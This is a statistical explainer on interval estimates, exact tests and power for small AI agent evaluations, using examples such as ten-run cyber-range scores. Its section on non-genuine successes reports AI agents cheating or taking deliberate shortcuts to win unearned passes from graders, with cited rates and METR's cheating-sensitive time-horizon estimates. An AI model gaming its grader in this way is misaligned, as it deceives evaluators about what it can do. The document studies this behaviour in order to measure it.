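The exact interval's guarantee also matters because, as Thulin shows, more data doesn't quickly remove the dips in Wilson's coverage. For true rates between 1% and 99%, Wilson's lowest coverage is about 93% with 250 observations and still no higher than 94% with 2,000. An evaluator could raise the nominal level of an approximate interval until its coverage never fell below 95%, but this tends to work worse than using the exact interval. In one of Thulin's comparisons, an adjusted Jeffreys interval needed 186 more observations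 than the exact one to reach the same average width.

The exact interval's guarantee holds only if the runs are independent and have the same chance of success, which weakens the case for relying on it in agent evaluations. Thulin argues that the binomial model, unlike most models, is often known to be accurate. That is true of drawing balls from an urn, but less certain for ten runs that share a server and software environment.

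The binomial distribution is a plausible model for the number of successes in separate runs of a program that searches for solutions partly at random. Barrero, R-Moreno and Camacho (2016) tested this model in *Improving experimental methods on success rates in Evolutionary Computation*, but their test could not have shown it to be wrong. They ran three problems 100,000 times each and a fourth 5,000 times, then drew groups of runs from the stored results and found that the numbers of successes followed the binomial distribution. Because they drew the groups at random, with replacement, the counts would have been binomial even if the original runs had influenced one another.

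If the model is slightly off, an interval with a theoretical coverage of 98% has more room for error than one with 92%. That is a reasonable argument for the exact interval, but its extra width was not chosen to match the size of the model's error and may be far too small.

### Jeffreys, mid-P and Blaker

Other methods fall between Wilson's interval and the exact one. The table compares three of them for 3 successes in 10 runs.

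| Method | Interval for 3 out of 10 | Coverage at a true rate of 30% | Always at least 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 92.4% | No |
| Jeffreys | 9.3% to 60.6% | 92.4% | No |
| Mid-P | 8.3% to 62.0% | 96.1% | No |
| Blaker | 8.7% to 61.9% | 96.1% | Yes |
| Exact | 6.7% to 65.2% | 98.9% | Yes |

The *Jeffreys interval*, which Brown and colleagues recommend alongside Wilson's for small samples, is a Bayesian credible interval whose prior gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. In a later theoretical paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that the coverage of both intervals fluctuates around the stated level. The Jeffreys prior arguably suits agent tasks, because a model nearly always fails or nearly always completes many of them. However, the Jeffreys interval for 0 out of 10 ends at 21.7%,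 and at true rates just above that its coverage is only about 87%.

The *mid-P interval* changes the exact test by counting only half the probability of the observed score. For the lower limit after 3 successes, it adds the chance of 4 or more to half the chance of exactly 3. This removes most of the excess width, but coverage can now fall below the stated level. With ten runs and a true rate of 26%, it is 92.7%. In their comment on Brown and colleagues' paper, Agresti and Coull considered mid-P close to a gold standard for such problems.

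*Blaker's interval*, from 2000, keeps the guarantee but does not limit the error at each end to 2.5%. At a true rate of 30%, it can exclude both a score of 0 (2.8% probability) and scores of 7 or more (1.1%), because their combined probability is below 5%. It always lies inside the exact interval, and for 3 successes in 10 runs it is about 5 percentage points narrower.

Park and Leemis recommend Blaker's interval over the exact one whenever coverage must not fall below the stated level. Thulin prefers the exact one because Blaker's method occasionally produces two separate ranges instead of one. Other short intervals with guaranteed coverage have odd properties too. For example, part of the 90% Blyth-Still-Casella interval, the shortest of all, can lie outside the 95% interval.

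Park and Leemis have the stronger argument on width, but the exact interval is easier for readers to check because nearly every statistics package includes it. Blaker's interval is available in R, a statistical programming language, but not in SciPy's standard function. An evaluator who needs a guarantee and can't do more runs might find the 5-point difference in width worth the extra work of using Blaker's.

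Combining intervals improves very little on using Wilson's alone. Park and Leemis tried every combination of five intervals, including Wilson's and the exact one, to get coverage as close to 95% as possible. With ten runs, the best combination's coverage differed from 95% by 1.63 percentage points on average, compared with 1.66 for Wilson's interval alone.

### Which one to report

Wilson's interval is the better choice for describing results. Readers of a table with dozens of cells want error bars that contain the true success rate about 95% of the time and are no wider than necessary, and an occasional cell with 92% coverage does little harm. Barrero and colleagues reached the same conclusion for repeated program runs. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson's interval to the exact one for language models, while Anglin considers either reasonable.

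The exact interval is better when someone will act on a limit and one that is too tight would do harm. For instance, a developer might promise that a model's success rate at a dangerous task is below some threshold. Wilson's good average coverage doesn't help the person relying on that promise if the true rate is one where its coverage dips. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. Ten runs will rarely support a useful promise, though. After 3 successes, the exact upper limit is 65.2%.

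Evaluators should choose the method before they see the results. Suppose a safety policy applies to any model whose true success rate is shown to exceed 10%. After 3 successes in 10 runs, Wilson's interval lies above 10% but the exact interval doesn't, so an evaluator who chose the method afterwards could decide whether the policy applies.

The same goes for choosing between a two-sided interval and a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% allowance at one end. From 2004 to 2007, StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, used a rule that based this choice on the observed result. Its maintainer removed the rule because coverage fell below 95% for some true rates. With ten runs, an evaluator who switched to a one-sided limit only after ten failures would report an upper limit of 25.9% instead of 30.8%. If the true rate were 26%, coverage would then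 be 92.7%, even though every interval was calculated with an exact formula.

Barrero and colleagues also recommend publishing the number of successes and the number of runs with every interval, so readers can recalculate it by another method. A complete entry might read "3 of 10 runs succeeded (30%; 95% Wilson interval 11% to 60%)".

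## What do 0 out of 10 and 10 out of 10 show?

Scores of 0 out of 10 and 10 out of 10 each fit a wide range of true success rates, so they don't prove that an agent can't do a task or has mastered it. An agent with a true success rate of 10% will score 0 out of 10 in 35% of sets of ten runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% will score 10 out of 10 equally often.

### The highest rate that ten failures allow

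If the true success rate is p, each run fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The *one-sided 95% upper bound* is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the upper bound is 25.9%. An agent with a higher true success rate would fail all ten runs less than 5% of the time.

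The two-sided exact interval has a higher upper limit, 30.8%, which is the figure to report unless the evaluator chose a one-sided bound in advance. Bland's *Detecting a single event* tabulates the two-sided limit for sample sizes from 10 to 2,000.

A shortcut gives roughly the same answer without roots. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this *rule of three* in 1983 in a medical paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

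In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. One paper had called its operation the method of choice, and Eypasch considered such statements premature or even irresponsible when based on a single series.

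Eypasch recommends the rule of three for more than 30 observations. At ten runs it gives an upper bound of 30%, which is about 4 percentage points too high, so the exact formula is better. The rule is still useful for planning. Getting the upper bound down to 10% takes about 30 runs with no successes, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300.

Bland also works out how many observations give a 90% chance of seeing a rare event at least once. For an event that happens once in 100 trials, the answer is 229. By the same calculation, ten runs give a 90% chance of at least one success only if the agent's true success rate is at least 20.6%.

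### Why the upper bound is a poor estimate

The upper bound is the worst case that fits the data reasonably well, and it depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that fails all of 10 runs has an upper bound of 26%, while one that fails all of 100 has an upper bound of 3%, but the higher bound doesn't mean the first model is more capable.

Combining bounds also gives poor estimates, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) points out. Suppose an agent scores 0 out of 10 on each of three tasks, and someone multiplies the three upper bounds to estimate its chance of completing all three. This assumes that every true rate equals its upper bound of 25.9%. If they all did, the chance of 30 straight failures would be 1 in 8,000.

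Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after no successes in n runs, which gives 4% for ten runs. The Bayesian posterior mean is 8.3% with a uniform prior and 4.5% with the Jeffreys prior. Ten failures contain too little information to choose between these figures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends basing the prior on what is already known about the case, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems right for a decision that needs a single best estimate, but a reader who doubts the prior will also want the bound.

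### Ten successes out of ten

Swapping successes and failures gives the bounds for a perfect score. The one-sided lower bound is 74.1%, the two-sided exact interval starts at 69.2%, and the rule of three gives 70%. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would score 10 out of 10 in about 6% of sets of ten runs.

A perfect record over fewer runs is weaker evidence. In its comparison of open and closed models, the AI Security Institute gave each model five attempts at each task and compared costs on tasks that both models solved with "100% reliability". The exact interval for 5 out of 5 starts at 48%, so a model's true success rate on any one of those tasks could be about half.

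Perfect scores also make it hard to find where a model's ability ends. The AI Security Institute estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more. Its estimated horizon had a very large upper error bar because there were no failures from which to judge how much longer a task it could handle.

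### One success proves more than ten failures

If an agent's true success rate were zero, no run could succeed. A single genuine success therefore proves that the agent can do the task under the test conditions, no matter how many other runs failed.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on this reasoning. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step network simulation in 1 of 10 attempts. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that the model can autonomously attack small, weakly defended business systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They added that the simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the goal.

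That conclusion is sound, but one success in ten runs barely narrows down the success rate. The exact interval is 0.3% to 44.5%.

Ten failures can't prove that an agent is unable to do a task, since no number of failures rules out a small positive success rate. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, because someone who can keep trying may need only one success. At a true success rate of 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

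Failures also depend on the test conditions. In the AI Security Institute's token-budget experiments, agents solved about 8% of tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An upper bound on the success rate calculated from runs at the lower limit doesn't apply at the higher one.

A model may also fail for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The following month, a newer checkpoint of the model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, though this doesn't prove that the April version could have done it.

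When failed runs are spread over many tasks, the upper bound applies to the average success rate across those tasks. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 samples on a benchmark with 41 tasks. The one-sided upper bound for 0 out of 41 is 7%, but if the model tried each task once, the bound for any single task is 95%.

### When a success isn't genuine

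One success doesn't prove that the agent can do the task if the grader made a mistake or the agent took a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. Suppose an agent can't do a task, but the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs. The chance of at least one false success in ten runs is then about 10%. If the grader wrongly passes 5%, the chance is 40%.

False successes can be much more common than that. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review 3,810 passing runs from five agent benchmarks. They looked for *unearned passes*, in which the agent got full credit without a real solution, either through a deliberate shortcut or because the grader accepted wrong or incomplete work. Among the passed tasks they compared on one software benchmark, they confirmed deliberate shortcuts on 73% for Anthropic's Claude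 Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rates also depend on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took confirmed shortcuts on 68% of the tasks it passed on that benchmark and 13% of those it passed on another. An evaluator therefore can't correct a success rate by subtracting a false-success rate measured elsewhere.

Reading the transcripts is the more direct remedy and is often feasible with ten runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff manually review transcripts for all the capability evaluations the institute publishes, and that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat at least some of the time.

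Evaluators must then decide how to count the runs in which the agent cheated. The research non-profit METR (2026) faced this problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, this time for a 50% success rate:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

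The 95% interval around the standard estimate was 5 to 40 hours, so both alternatives fall outside it. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The same choice arises in a single cell. If an agent passes 3 of 10 runs but cheats in two of those passes, its score could be 3 out of 10, 1 out of 10 or, with the cheating runs discarded, 1 out of 8. Discarding them could inflate the score if the agent cheats most often when it is about to fail, because the remaining runs would then tend to be easier. The one success without cheating still proves that the agent can do the task.

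### The chance of repeated success

People who rely on an agent often want to know whether it will succeed every time. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of eight successes in a row is p⁸. After 9 successes in 10 runs, the best guess for p is 90%, which puts that chance at 43%. But Wilson's interval for p runs from 59.6% to 98.2%, which gives a range of about 2% to 87% for p⁸. Even after 10 out of 10, the one-sided lower bound on the chance of eight more successes is only 9%.

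Bjarnason and colleagues describe a way to estimate *pass^k*, the chance that k attempts all succeed. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failures. For example, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten. If all ten runs succeed, all 45 groups are free of failures and the estimate is 100%. With one failure, only 9 groups are, and the estimate falls by 80 percentage points to 20%. With two failures, only one group is, and the estimate is about 2%.

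The power formula gives the wrong answer when applied to an average over many tasks. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' software agents succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. If every task had that success rate, the agent would succeed in all of five attempts on only 0.5% of tasks, and in at least one of five on 88%. The measured figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. Because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, consistent success was far more common than the average would lead you to expect, and retrying helped less.

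### Attempts and dollars per success

For someone who needs only one success, the useful figure is the expected number of attempts, 1/p, where p is the success rate. After 3 successes in 10 runs, the best guess is 3.3 attempts, but the Wilson interval for p gives a range of about 1.7 to 9.3.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber capabilities, proposes reporting the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On one of Irregular's challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 a run, so each success cost about $224. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved, because many attackers could afford to keep trying until they succeed.

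The argument is convincing when failure has few consequences. Irregular accepts that it works less well when a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off that route of attack, because the chance of succeeding within a few tries then matters more than cost. Prices also change, and test environments often lack the defences that would make a real attack more expensive.

Ten runs are a poor basis for calculating cost per success. A model with a 1.7% success rate would score 0 out of 10 in 84% of cells, leaving no successes to divide by. The table also shows the cost per success for higher scores, assuming that every run costs $85, as with Claude Opus 4.6.

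| Successes in 10 runs | Cost per success | Range across Wilson's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | $306 or more |
| 1 | $850 | $210 to $4,755 |
| 3 | $283 | $141 to $789 |
| 6 | $142 | $102 to $272 |
| 10 | $85 | $85 to $118 |

For unsolved tasks, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. If the true success rate is at most 3/n after n failed runs, as the rule of three gives, the expected cost per success is at least n/3 times the cost of a run, or a third of the money spent. A task still unsolved after $10,000 would cost at least about $3,300 per success, while one abandoned after $2 might cost as little as 67 cents.

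Cheap models need many more runs for this reason. The AI Security Institute put the cost of a 100-million-token run of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19. Ten failures at that price would show only that a success costs at least about $4.

The AI Security Institute chooses token budgets using Irregular's metric, the cost per success, which it calculates at several token limits. It expects the cost to be high at low limits, where few runs succeed, and at very high limits, where extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Both organisations found this pattern on difficult tasks, and the limit with the lowest cost per success is the most economical budget. With only ten runs at each limit, though, that low point could easily be luck. At $85 a run, getting three successes instead of two cuts the cost per success from $425 to $283.

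## How far apart must two models be before ten runs each can tell them apart?

On the 32-step network simulation, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both scores are noisy, and the gap between them is noisier than either, so twice as many successes does not show that Mythos Preview is clearly better. The AI Security Institute also describes the newer checkpoint as stronger than the earlier one, which also scored 3 of 10, but the better evidence for that is Cooling Tower, which only the newer checkpoint completed.

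*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robot-control software often use only 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often don't say whether the resulting comparisons are statistically valid.

### Counting the ways to split nine successes

Fisher's *exact test* starts by assuming that the two models have the same true success rate. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. Under that assumption, each run was equally likely to be one of the nine successes, and the split between the models was due to chance.

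There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of 20 runs succeed. There are 120 ways to place three successes among GPT-5.5's ten runs and 210 ways to place the other six among Mythos Preview's ten, so GPT-5.5 gets exactly three in 120 × 210 = 25,200 ways, or 15% of the total. The table gives the same calculation for every split in which Mythos Preview has more successes.

| GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Ways | Share of all ways |
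|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 450 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7 | 5,400 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 25,200 | 15.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 52,920 | 31.5% |

The first four rows are at least as lopsided as the real result, and their probabilities add up to 18.5%. A two-sided test also counts the mirror-image splits in which GPT-5.5 is ahead, because an evaluator would have found those just as striking, and this doubles the figure to 37%.

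This is the *p-value*, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. By convention, researchers call a difference *statistically significant* when the p-value is 5% or less, and 37% is far above that. Even if the evaluator had decided in advance to test only whether Mythos Preview was better, the p-value would be 18.5%.

### An interval for the difference

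A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. In 1998 Robert Newcombe proposed an interval for the difference that uses only the two Wilson intervals. Here those run from 10.8% to 60.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 31.3% to 83.2% for Mythos Preview.

The observed difference is 30 percentage points. The true difference could be smaller if Mythos Preview was lucky, if GPT-5.5 was unlucky, or both. Mythos Preview's lower limit is 28.7 points below its score, and GPT-5.5's upper limit is 30.3 points above its own. Adding these two distances would assume that both models had extreme luck, in opposite directions, at the same time. Independent errors partly cancel, so Newcombe combined them as one combines the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

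Lower limit = 30 − √(28.7² + 30.3²), which is about −12

The upper limit uses the other two distances, 23.2 points from Mythos Preview's score to its upper limit and 19.2 points from GPT-5.5's score to its lower limit:

Upper limit = 30 + √(23.2² + 19.2²), which is about +60

So the data are consistent with anything from a 12-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 60-point lead for Mythos Preview. The interval contains zero, which agrees with Fisher's test. But it also contains a 50-point lead for Mythos Preview, so the result is no evidence that the models are equally good.

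The usual error-bar formula for the difference between two rates fails in the same way as the one for single rates, described earlier. If two models both score 0 out of 10, it gives a difference of exactly zero with no uncertainty, while Newcombe's interval for the same results runs from −28 to +28 points. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual formula's intervals contained the true difference far too rarely in small samples. They accept that Newcombe's interval is better but find it harder to implement. That seems a weak objection for a single comparison, since anyone with two Wilson intervals can finish the calculation in a spreadsheet.

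### Why overlapping error bars don't settle it

Many readers just check whether the two error bars overlap. Arawjo lists this as a common practice and says it doesn't answer which model is best. In a note on one of their own tables, Jin and colleagues similarly warn that separate intervals for two conditions are not a test of the difference between them.

Requiring that two intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference between models. The intervals separate only when the gap between the observed success rates exceeds the sum of two distances, each running from one model's rate to the end of its interval nearest the other's rate. For 3 and 6 successes out of 10, that sum is 59 points. The difference becomes clear once the gap exceeds the hypotenuse of a right triangle with those distances as its legs, which is about 42 points. When the two distances are equal, the gap must be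 41% larger than necessary for the intervals to separate.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison shows a difference. If one model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and the other in 8 of 10, their Wilson intervals are 5.7% to 51.0% and 49.0% to 94.3%, which overlap by two points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.023, and Newcombe's interval puts the second model 16 to 80 points ahead.

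A real example comes from Chen, Hadfield and colleagues (2026), in *VoLo*, who built a system in which a language model directs a robot arm by choosing among several tools. They tried four versions on a real robot, with 42 runs each:

| Version | Successes in 42 runs | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-control model on its own | 6 (14.3%) | 6.7% to 27.8% |
| Language model with that model as its only tool | 17 (40.5%) | 27.0% to 55.5% |
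| Language model with all tools | 18 (42.9%) | 29.1% to 57.8% |
| Language model with every tool except that model | 19 (45.2%) | 31.2% to 60.1% |

The first two intervals overlap slightly, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1.3% if all the runs were independent, so someone judging by overlap would have missed a real improvement. The last three intervals overlap almost completely, and Chen and colleagues sensibly decline to rank those versions without a larger study. In their simulated tests, which had many more runs, the full system came first and the version that did best here was far behind.

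Bars that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, at least when an evaluator compares only two models. Overlap doesn't show whether the models differ.

### The probability that one model is better

A Bayesian calculation, unlike a p-value, can give the probability that Mythos Preview is really the better of the two, which is what most people want to know. The calculation requires a prior. With a uniform prior, the ten runs of each model give a Beta(4, 8) distribution for GPT-5.5's success rate and a Beta(7, 5) distribution for Mythos Preview's. The exact probability that Mythos Preview's rate is higher is then 90%. Bowyer and colleagues supply a few lines of code that estimate this kind of probability by drawing thousands of pairs of rates from two such distributions and counting how often one model's rate is higher.

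The same data can give both a p-value of 37% and a 90% probability that Mythos Preview is better, because the two figures measure different things. The p-value is the probability of seeing scores at least this extreme if the models were equally good. The 90% is a Bayesian estimate of how likely Mythos Preview is to be the better model, given the scores. Subtracting the p-value from 100% therefore doesn't give the probability that the models differ.

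Half of the 37% comes from splits in which GPT-5.5 is ahead, which have no bearing on whether Mythos Preview is better. Leaving those out gives a one-sided figure of 18.5%. In 1969 Patricia Altham showed that this one-sided figure is itself a Bayesian probability under an unusual prior. In this case the prior gives GPT-5.5 an imaginary success and Mythos Preview an imaginary failure, and the chance that GPT-5.5 is the better model is 18.5%. Bowyer and colleagues call such priors highly conservative. A uniform prior gives each model one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so it favors neither, and the chance drops to 9.9%.

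The 90% depends on that prior more than it appears to. A uniform prior on each rate gives zero probability to the two models being equally good, and it treats a gap of 70 points as quite possible. Suppose an evaluator instead started with a 50% probability that the two rates were the same, which might be a reasonable simplification for two checkpoints of one model. After 3 and 6 successes, the probabilities would be 46% for no difference, 48% for Mythos Preview being better and 5% for GPT-5.5 being better. The data hardly help to establish whether the rates differ, and mostly indicate which model is better if they do.

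A 90% probability that one model is better can also arise by chance. With ten runs each and a uniform prior, the probability is at least 90% whenever the gap is three successes or more. Two models that both have a true success rate of 50% produce such a gap in 26% of comparisons.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) uses a similar case to argue for publishing the number of trials along with the percentage. One robot policy (the program that controls the robot) succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts at a pancake task and another in 11 of 17. With uniform priors, the lower scorer has an 11% chance of being the better policy, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 26%. The same percentages from more trials would justify a much firmer conclusion. With 30 and 60 successes in 100 runs each, the probability that Mythos Preview is better would be above 99.99%.

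So 90% is a reasonable guide for someone who has to pick one of the two models and loses little by being wrong, but it is weak support for a published claim that one model outperforms the other.

### The smallest gaps that count

With ten runs per model, there are few enough possible pairs of scores to list every significant one. Under Fisher's test, a model that scores 0 out of 10 differs significantly only from one that scores at least 5, and a model that scores 3 only from one that scores at least 9.

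These requirements are stricter than they need to be to keep false positives within 5%. Fisher's test compares a result only with others that have the same total number of successes, and small samples allow very few of those. With nine successes in total, the possible p-values are about 0.01%, 0.5%, 7%, 37% and 100%. The largest below 5% is 0.5%, which comes from a split of 1 and 8. So when two models with the same true rate total nine successes, the test wrongly finds a difference only 0.5% of the time. Over all possible totals, two models with the same true rate of 50% give a significant result 1.3% of the time.

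Fisher's approach fits an experiment in which the total is fixed. His example was a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She knew that four of her eight cups were of each kind, so she would always name four as milk-first. An evaluator who does ten runs per model fixes the number of runs but not the total number of successes.

George Barnard proposed a test for this situation in 1945. It covers every possible pair of scores, whatever their total. For a given shared true rate, it adds up the binomial probabilities of all pairs at least as extreme as the observed one. Because the shared rate is unknown, the test repeats this calculation for every rate from 0% to 100% and takes the largest sum. For 3 and 6 out of 10, that is 26%, at a shared rate of 50%.

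Barnard's test needs a rule for deciding which pairs are more extreme, and the usual one divides the gap by its standard error. In 1970 R. D. Boschloo suggested ranking the pairs by Fisher's p-value instead. Boschloo's test always finds a difference when Fisher's does, and sometimes when Fisher's doesn't. SciPy includes all three tests:

```python
from scipy.stats import fisher_exact, barnard_exact, boschloo_exact
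table = [[3, 6], [7, 4]]   # successes, then failures; one column per model
[test(table).pvalue for test in (fisher_exact, barnard_exact, boschloo_exact)]
```

At ten runs per model, Barnard's and Boschloo's tests agree at the 5% level on every possible pair of scores. Newcombe's interval excludes zero for exactly the pairs that these tests find significant. The table shows how high a second model must score to differ significantly from a lower-scoring one, with the overlap rule for comparison.

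| Lower score out of 10 | Barnard, Boschloo or Newcombe | Fisher | Wilson intervals don't overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Impossible |
| 6 | 10 | Impossible | Impossible |

If the total number of successes is not treated as fixed, the difference needed for significance is usually one success smaller. The false positive rate still stays below 5%, since two identical models differ significantly at most 4.2% of the time under Barnard's or Boschloo's test.

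Fisher objected strongly to Barnard's test, and Barnard eventually withdrew it. Many statisticians have since come to favor it, and it seems the right choice for agent evaluations because the design fixes only the number of runs. Fisher's test is still the best known, and readers can check it by hand. As with intervals, evaluators should choose the test before the runs, since 3 successes against 8 is a significant difference under Barnard's test but not under Fisher's.

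### How often ten runs detect a real difference

The table covers observed scores, whereas the *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size. Power equals the sum of the probabilities, given the two true rates, of every pair of scores that would be significant.

Suppose GPT-5.5's true success rate is 30% and Mythos Preview's is 60%. Fisher's test then gives a significant result in only 12% of experiments. The most likely scores are 3 and 6 successes, and that difference isn't significant. The result can be significant only if Mythos Preview scores above its true rate or GPT-5.5 scores below its own. The table gives the test's power for other pairs of true rates.

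| True success rates | Fisher | Barnard or Boschloo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 30% and 60% | 12% | 25% |
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 47% |
| 20% and 80% | 64% | 81% |
| 15% and 85% | 83% | 93% |

In the first row, the models don't differ, so any difference detected is a false alarm. Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. With ten runs each, that requires a true gap of about 60 points under Barnard's or Boschloo's test and nearly 70 under Fisher's. The required gap is somewhat smaller if one rate is very close to 0% or 100%. Ten runs can therefore separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds, but little else. A later section covers how many runs smaller gaps require.

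The robot experiments in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern. One policy succeeded at cleaning up a spill 80% of the time with one set of objects and 28% with another. Statistical tests that allow checking the results after every trial detected this gap within 7 to 14 trials per set. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, none of the tests detected the difference after 100 trials each.

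Gaps of about 30 points fall in between and are easy to overinterpret. Jin and colleagues gave a robot a sense of touch, and its successes at picking up a potato chip rose from 3 in 20 to 9 in 20. They describe their physical results, which include a smaller gain at wiping a table, as direct evidence that touch is indispensable for such tasks. Fisher's exact test on the potato chip results gives a p-value of 0.08. Touch probably helps, but by this test, 20 trials with it and 20 without don't establish that it does, let alone that it is indispensable.

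Even when power is low, the higher scorer is usually the better model if the true gap is large. With true rates of 30% and 60%, the better model scores higher in 88% of experiments, ties in 7% and scores lower in 5%. But an evaluator can't tell from the scores whether the true gap is that large or zero.

### Significant gaps are too big

When power is low, statistically significant differences give a misleading picture of the true gap's size. With ten runs per model, an observed gap must be at least 50 points to be significant under Fisher's test. If the true gap is 30 points, every significant result in the right direction therefore exaggerates it by at least 20 points.

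On average, the exaggeration is worse. With true rates of 30% and 60%, the gaps that reach significance average 64 points, more than twice the true gap of 30 points. Barnard's and Boschloo's tests count some smaller gaps as significant, which lowers the average to 57 points.

Any selection by significance has this effect. If many teams each compared two models with ten runs per model and announced only significant results, readers would see gaps of 50 points or more, even if most of the true gaps were around 30. Anyone who repeated one of the experiments would probably find a much smaller difference and might wrongly conclude that the models had changed. Publishing every comparison avoids the problem, and reporting an interval makes it less severe. For scores of 2 and 8, Newcombe's lower limit of 16 points shows that the true gap could be far below 60.

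### Rankings that come from noise

Results tables usually have more than two models, which makes large gaps more likely to appear by chance. Suppose five models all have a true success rate of 50% and get ten runs each. Their scores might typically be 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, which a reader would see as a ranking with a clear winner. The gap between the top and bottom models averages 3.6 successes, and it is at least three in 79% of experiments and at least five in 25%.

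The top score among the five models also overstates the winner's success rate, averaging 6.8 out of 10 when the true rate is 50%.

Five models make ten pairs, and each pair tested is another chance of a false alarm. Testing all ten with Boschloo's test gives at least one false alarm in 25% of experiments, compared with 9% for Fisher's stricter test. Testing only the top model against the bottom one doesn't help if the evaluator picks that pair after seeing the scores, because finding the largest gap means comparing all ten pairs.

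The number of pairs grows quickly. Arawjo gives the example of eight models and five prompts, whose 40 combinations make 780 pairs. If all 40 were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would still produce about 39 false positives.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, however the comparisons are related. For ten pairs, each p-value has to be 0.5% or less. With ten runs per model under Fisher's test, the higher score must then be at least 7 if the lower score is 0, at least 9 if it is 1, and 10 if it is 2 or 3. Scores of 1 and 8 give a p-value of 0.55%, slightly above the limit.

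In Jin and colleagues' trials, six world models guided a real robot in wiping a table and scored 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 out of 10. The best and worst differ significantly if we test only that pair, with a Fisher p-value of 3.3%. But six models make 15 pairs, which lowers the significance limit to 0.33%, and even this pair is far above it. If all six models had the group's average success rate of 18%, their scores would spread at least this widely about 8% of the time. Jin and colleagues say that the small samples and the zero scores limit how precisely anyone can rank these models.

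Their simulated tests with touch sensing had larger gaps. A system based on the world model Wan 2.2 plugged in an HDMI cable in all ten trials, while ACT, a simpler baseline, succeeded in two. At lifting a bottle, ACT succeeded eight times and Wan 2.2 never did. Each gap has a p-value of 0.07%, well below the limit of 0.42% for all 12 pairs of systems across the two tasks. Both systems average 50%, so they would tie in a ranking by average score, which would hide two of the clearest differences in the study.

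Evaluators can make the correction less strict by deciding beforehand which comparisons matter. If they only want to know whether any of four new models beats an existing one, there are four comparisons instead of ten, and the limit is 1.25%. The difference between scores of 0 and 6 is then significant, as is the difference between 1 and 8.

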